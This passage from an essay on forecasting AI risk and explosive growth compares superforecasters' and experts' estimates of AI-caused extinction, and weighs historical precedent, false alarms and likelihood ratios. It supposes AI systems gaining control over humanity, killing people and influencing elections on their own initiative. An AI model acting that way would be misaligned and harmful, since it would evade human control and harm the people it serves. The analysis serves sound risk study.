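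The forecast also depends on whether such AI arrives. In 2021 Davidson gave it a more than 30% chance of arriving this century, and a more than one-in-three chance of causing explosive growth if it did, or more than 10% overall. An appendix to the same report puts the overall figure at about 30%. His estimate of the chance that such AI arrives now looks low. Even the forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited in 2023 for their scepticism about AI risk gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their question covered only mental work, so an economy short of robots could still grow slowly.

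Economic data could outweigh the historical record. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for an approaching acceleration in growth, using measures such as wages and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. On American data up to 2014, five tests showed no movement towards an acceleration, and the other two showed such slow movement that they implied one around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040.

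Such statistics may not give much warning, however. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a revenue rate of $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is roughly 0.1% of world output. If an industry of that size tripled every year while everything else grew by 3%, world growth would be 3.2% in the first year, 4.7% in the third and 37% in the sixth. Hardly any industry keeps tripling for that long, and revenue overstates what an industry adds to output. But in this example, a forecaster who waited for world growth to leave its normal range would have about three years' notice of 37% growth. A better sign is whether AI revenue keeps multiplying once it reaches 1% or 2% of the economy, and whether it comes from replacing labour across many industries.

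### No technology has ended humanity

The argument from precedent looks stronger against an AI catastrophe, since no technology has ever wiped out humanity or taken control away from it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* listed other things that have never happened: nobody has built AGI, no supply chain has run entirely without people, and no technology that killed more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy. Cheap rifles are arguably an exception to the last. The reader suggested that sceptics can point to this history, while worried people have to explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so having a harder case to make doesn't excuse failing to persuade good forecasters.

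In the 2022 tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, both groups estimated the chance of such disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers, and each expert figure comes from specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
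| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Neither AI nor nuclear war has ever caused an extinction, yet the superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely to do so. They must have relied on more than the lack of precedent, which is the same for both.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the wording of the question. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. Replying to readers who discussed this finding under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee said that the effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, but that the organisers had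 not given this kind of framing much thought. A percentage scale may push people towards figures between 1 and 99, and examples of rare events, such as lightning deaths, may push them towards lower ones.

The two groups debated for four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, and hardly changed their views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events will not soon test those views. In support of this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits to how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate unprecedented events.

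### What sceptics and worried experts disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues had sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and worried experts work together for eight weeks to find out why their disagreement lasted. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who lowered their forecasts credited governments' early responses to GPT-4 rather than anything the sceptics had said.

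The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% and 88%. If nearly all the risk comes from such AI, the sceptics' forecasts imply about a 0.13% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe once it arrived. The worried group's forecasts imply about 23%, roughly 170 times higher.

Part of the reason was that the two groups started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared, and counted the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents as a precedent.

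This second class is relevant because greater intelligence is what people fear in AI, but the danger it suggests is easy to exaggerate. Most species survived the arrival of humans, and one worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often extinctions had followed. People also design AI systems and can test them first, which no species could do with humans. The class better supports the fear of losing control, since even the great apes that survived now depend on human decisions.

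The sceptics also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps less than the worried group did, and thought them a poor guide to the future. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045. So the sceptics were using slow change in the past mainly as evidence about when AI would have these effects.

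### How many real trials there have been

The record of past technologies is much less reassuring when we count only those that could have caused human extinction. After a thousand inventions without an extinction, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 0.1% chance of causing one, almost exactly the sceptics' starting estimate, but nearly all of those inventions were harmless. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are perhaps the only earlier technologies that could have ended humanity, and even they would probably leave survivors. Counting only those two, the rule gives a 25% chance for the third, but two cases are too few for a useful estimate.

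Only survivors can look back on history, but this selection effect does little to weaken humanity's record of avoiding catastrophe, and they would still know about a loss of control that left people alive. The bigger problem is that almost all of that record comes from before anyone had a technology of this kind.

Past false alarms are better evidence for the sceptics. During the Second World War, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In the 1970s biologists feared that genetic engineering would release new plagues, and later writers imagined tiny self-copying machines eating the planet. Karnofsky, who is worried about AI himself, accepts that most people who have claimed their own cause was enormously important must have been wrong.

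Failed alarms don't all deserve equal weight. The physicists checked their fear with a calculation, and nobody has a similar calculation for AI. The biologists took precautions, so the absence of plagues doesn't show there was no danger. Some alarms about smaller disasters were right, including the 1974 warning that chemicals in spray cans would damage the ozone layer.

Suppose a forecaster still finds some number of earlier warnings that were as convincing as the one about AI, and all of them were false. The table shows the prior that results from Laplace's rule, and how strong the specific evidence about AI would have to be to raise it to the worried group's 20%.

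| Equally convincing false alarms | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 250 |

Twenty is a generous count of warnings with serious specialist support, and a thousand is not credible. The lack of precedent can therefore lower a forecast to a few per cent, or perhaps 1%, but it can't justify 0.1% by itself. Anyone who gives that figure needs specific reasons to think AI is safer than one would infer from the record alone. The sceptics had reasons such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the likelihood that society would react to early harm, but these explain only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would not require reaching everyone, the two groups' medians were still 1% and 32%.

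Raising the estimate from a few per cent to 20% also takes evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that estimates of AI catastrophe fortunately have little empirical evidence behind them. Most of the case for a high number is therefore theoretical, and anyone who finds it convincing should ask how often similar theories have been right. A good theory can reasonably be expected to justify a likelihood ratio of five, but 25 is a lot to expect from a theory that nobody has been able to test.

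The participants named events that would provide stronger evidence. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 13, if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. It would rise to 1.5% if an AI influenced a democratic election on its own initiative. The median worried participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, a ratio of about 16 against catastrophe, if trusted experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The same solution would not change the sceptics' forecasts.

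The sceptics' reaction to two deadly incidents seems too small. Their forecast would be 1.3%, well below the 4.5% that a record of twenty false alarms supports before counting any evidence about AI. Even so, many of them considered their existing forecasts worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.
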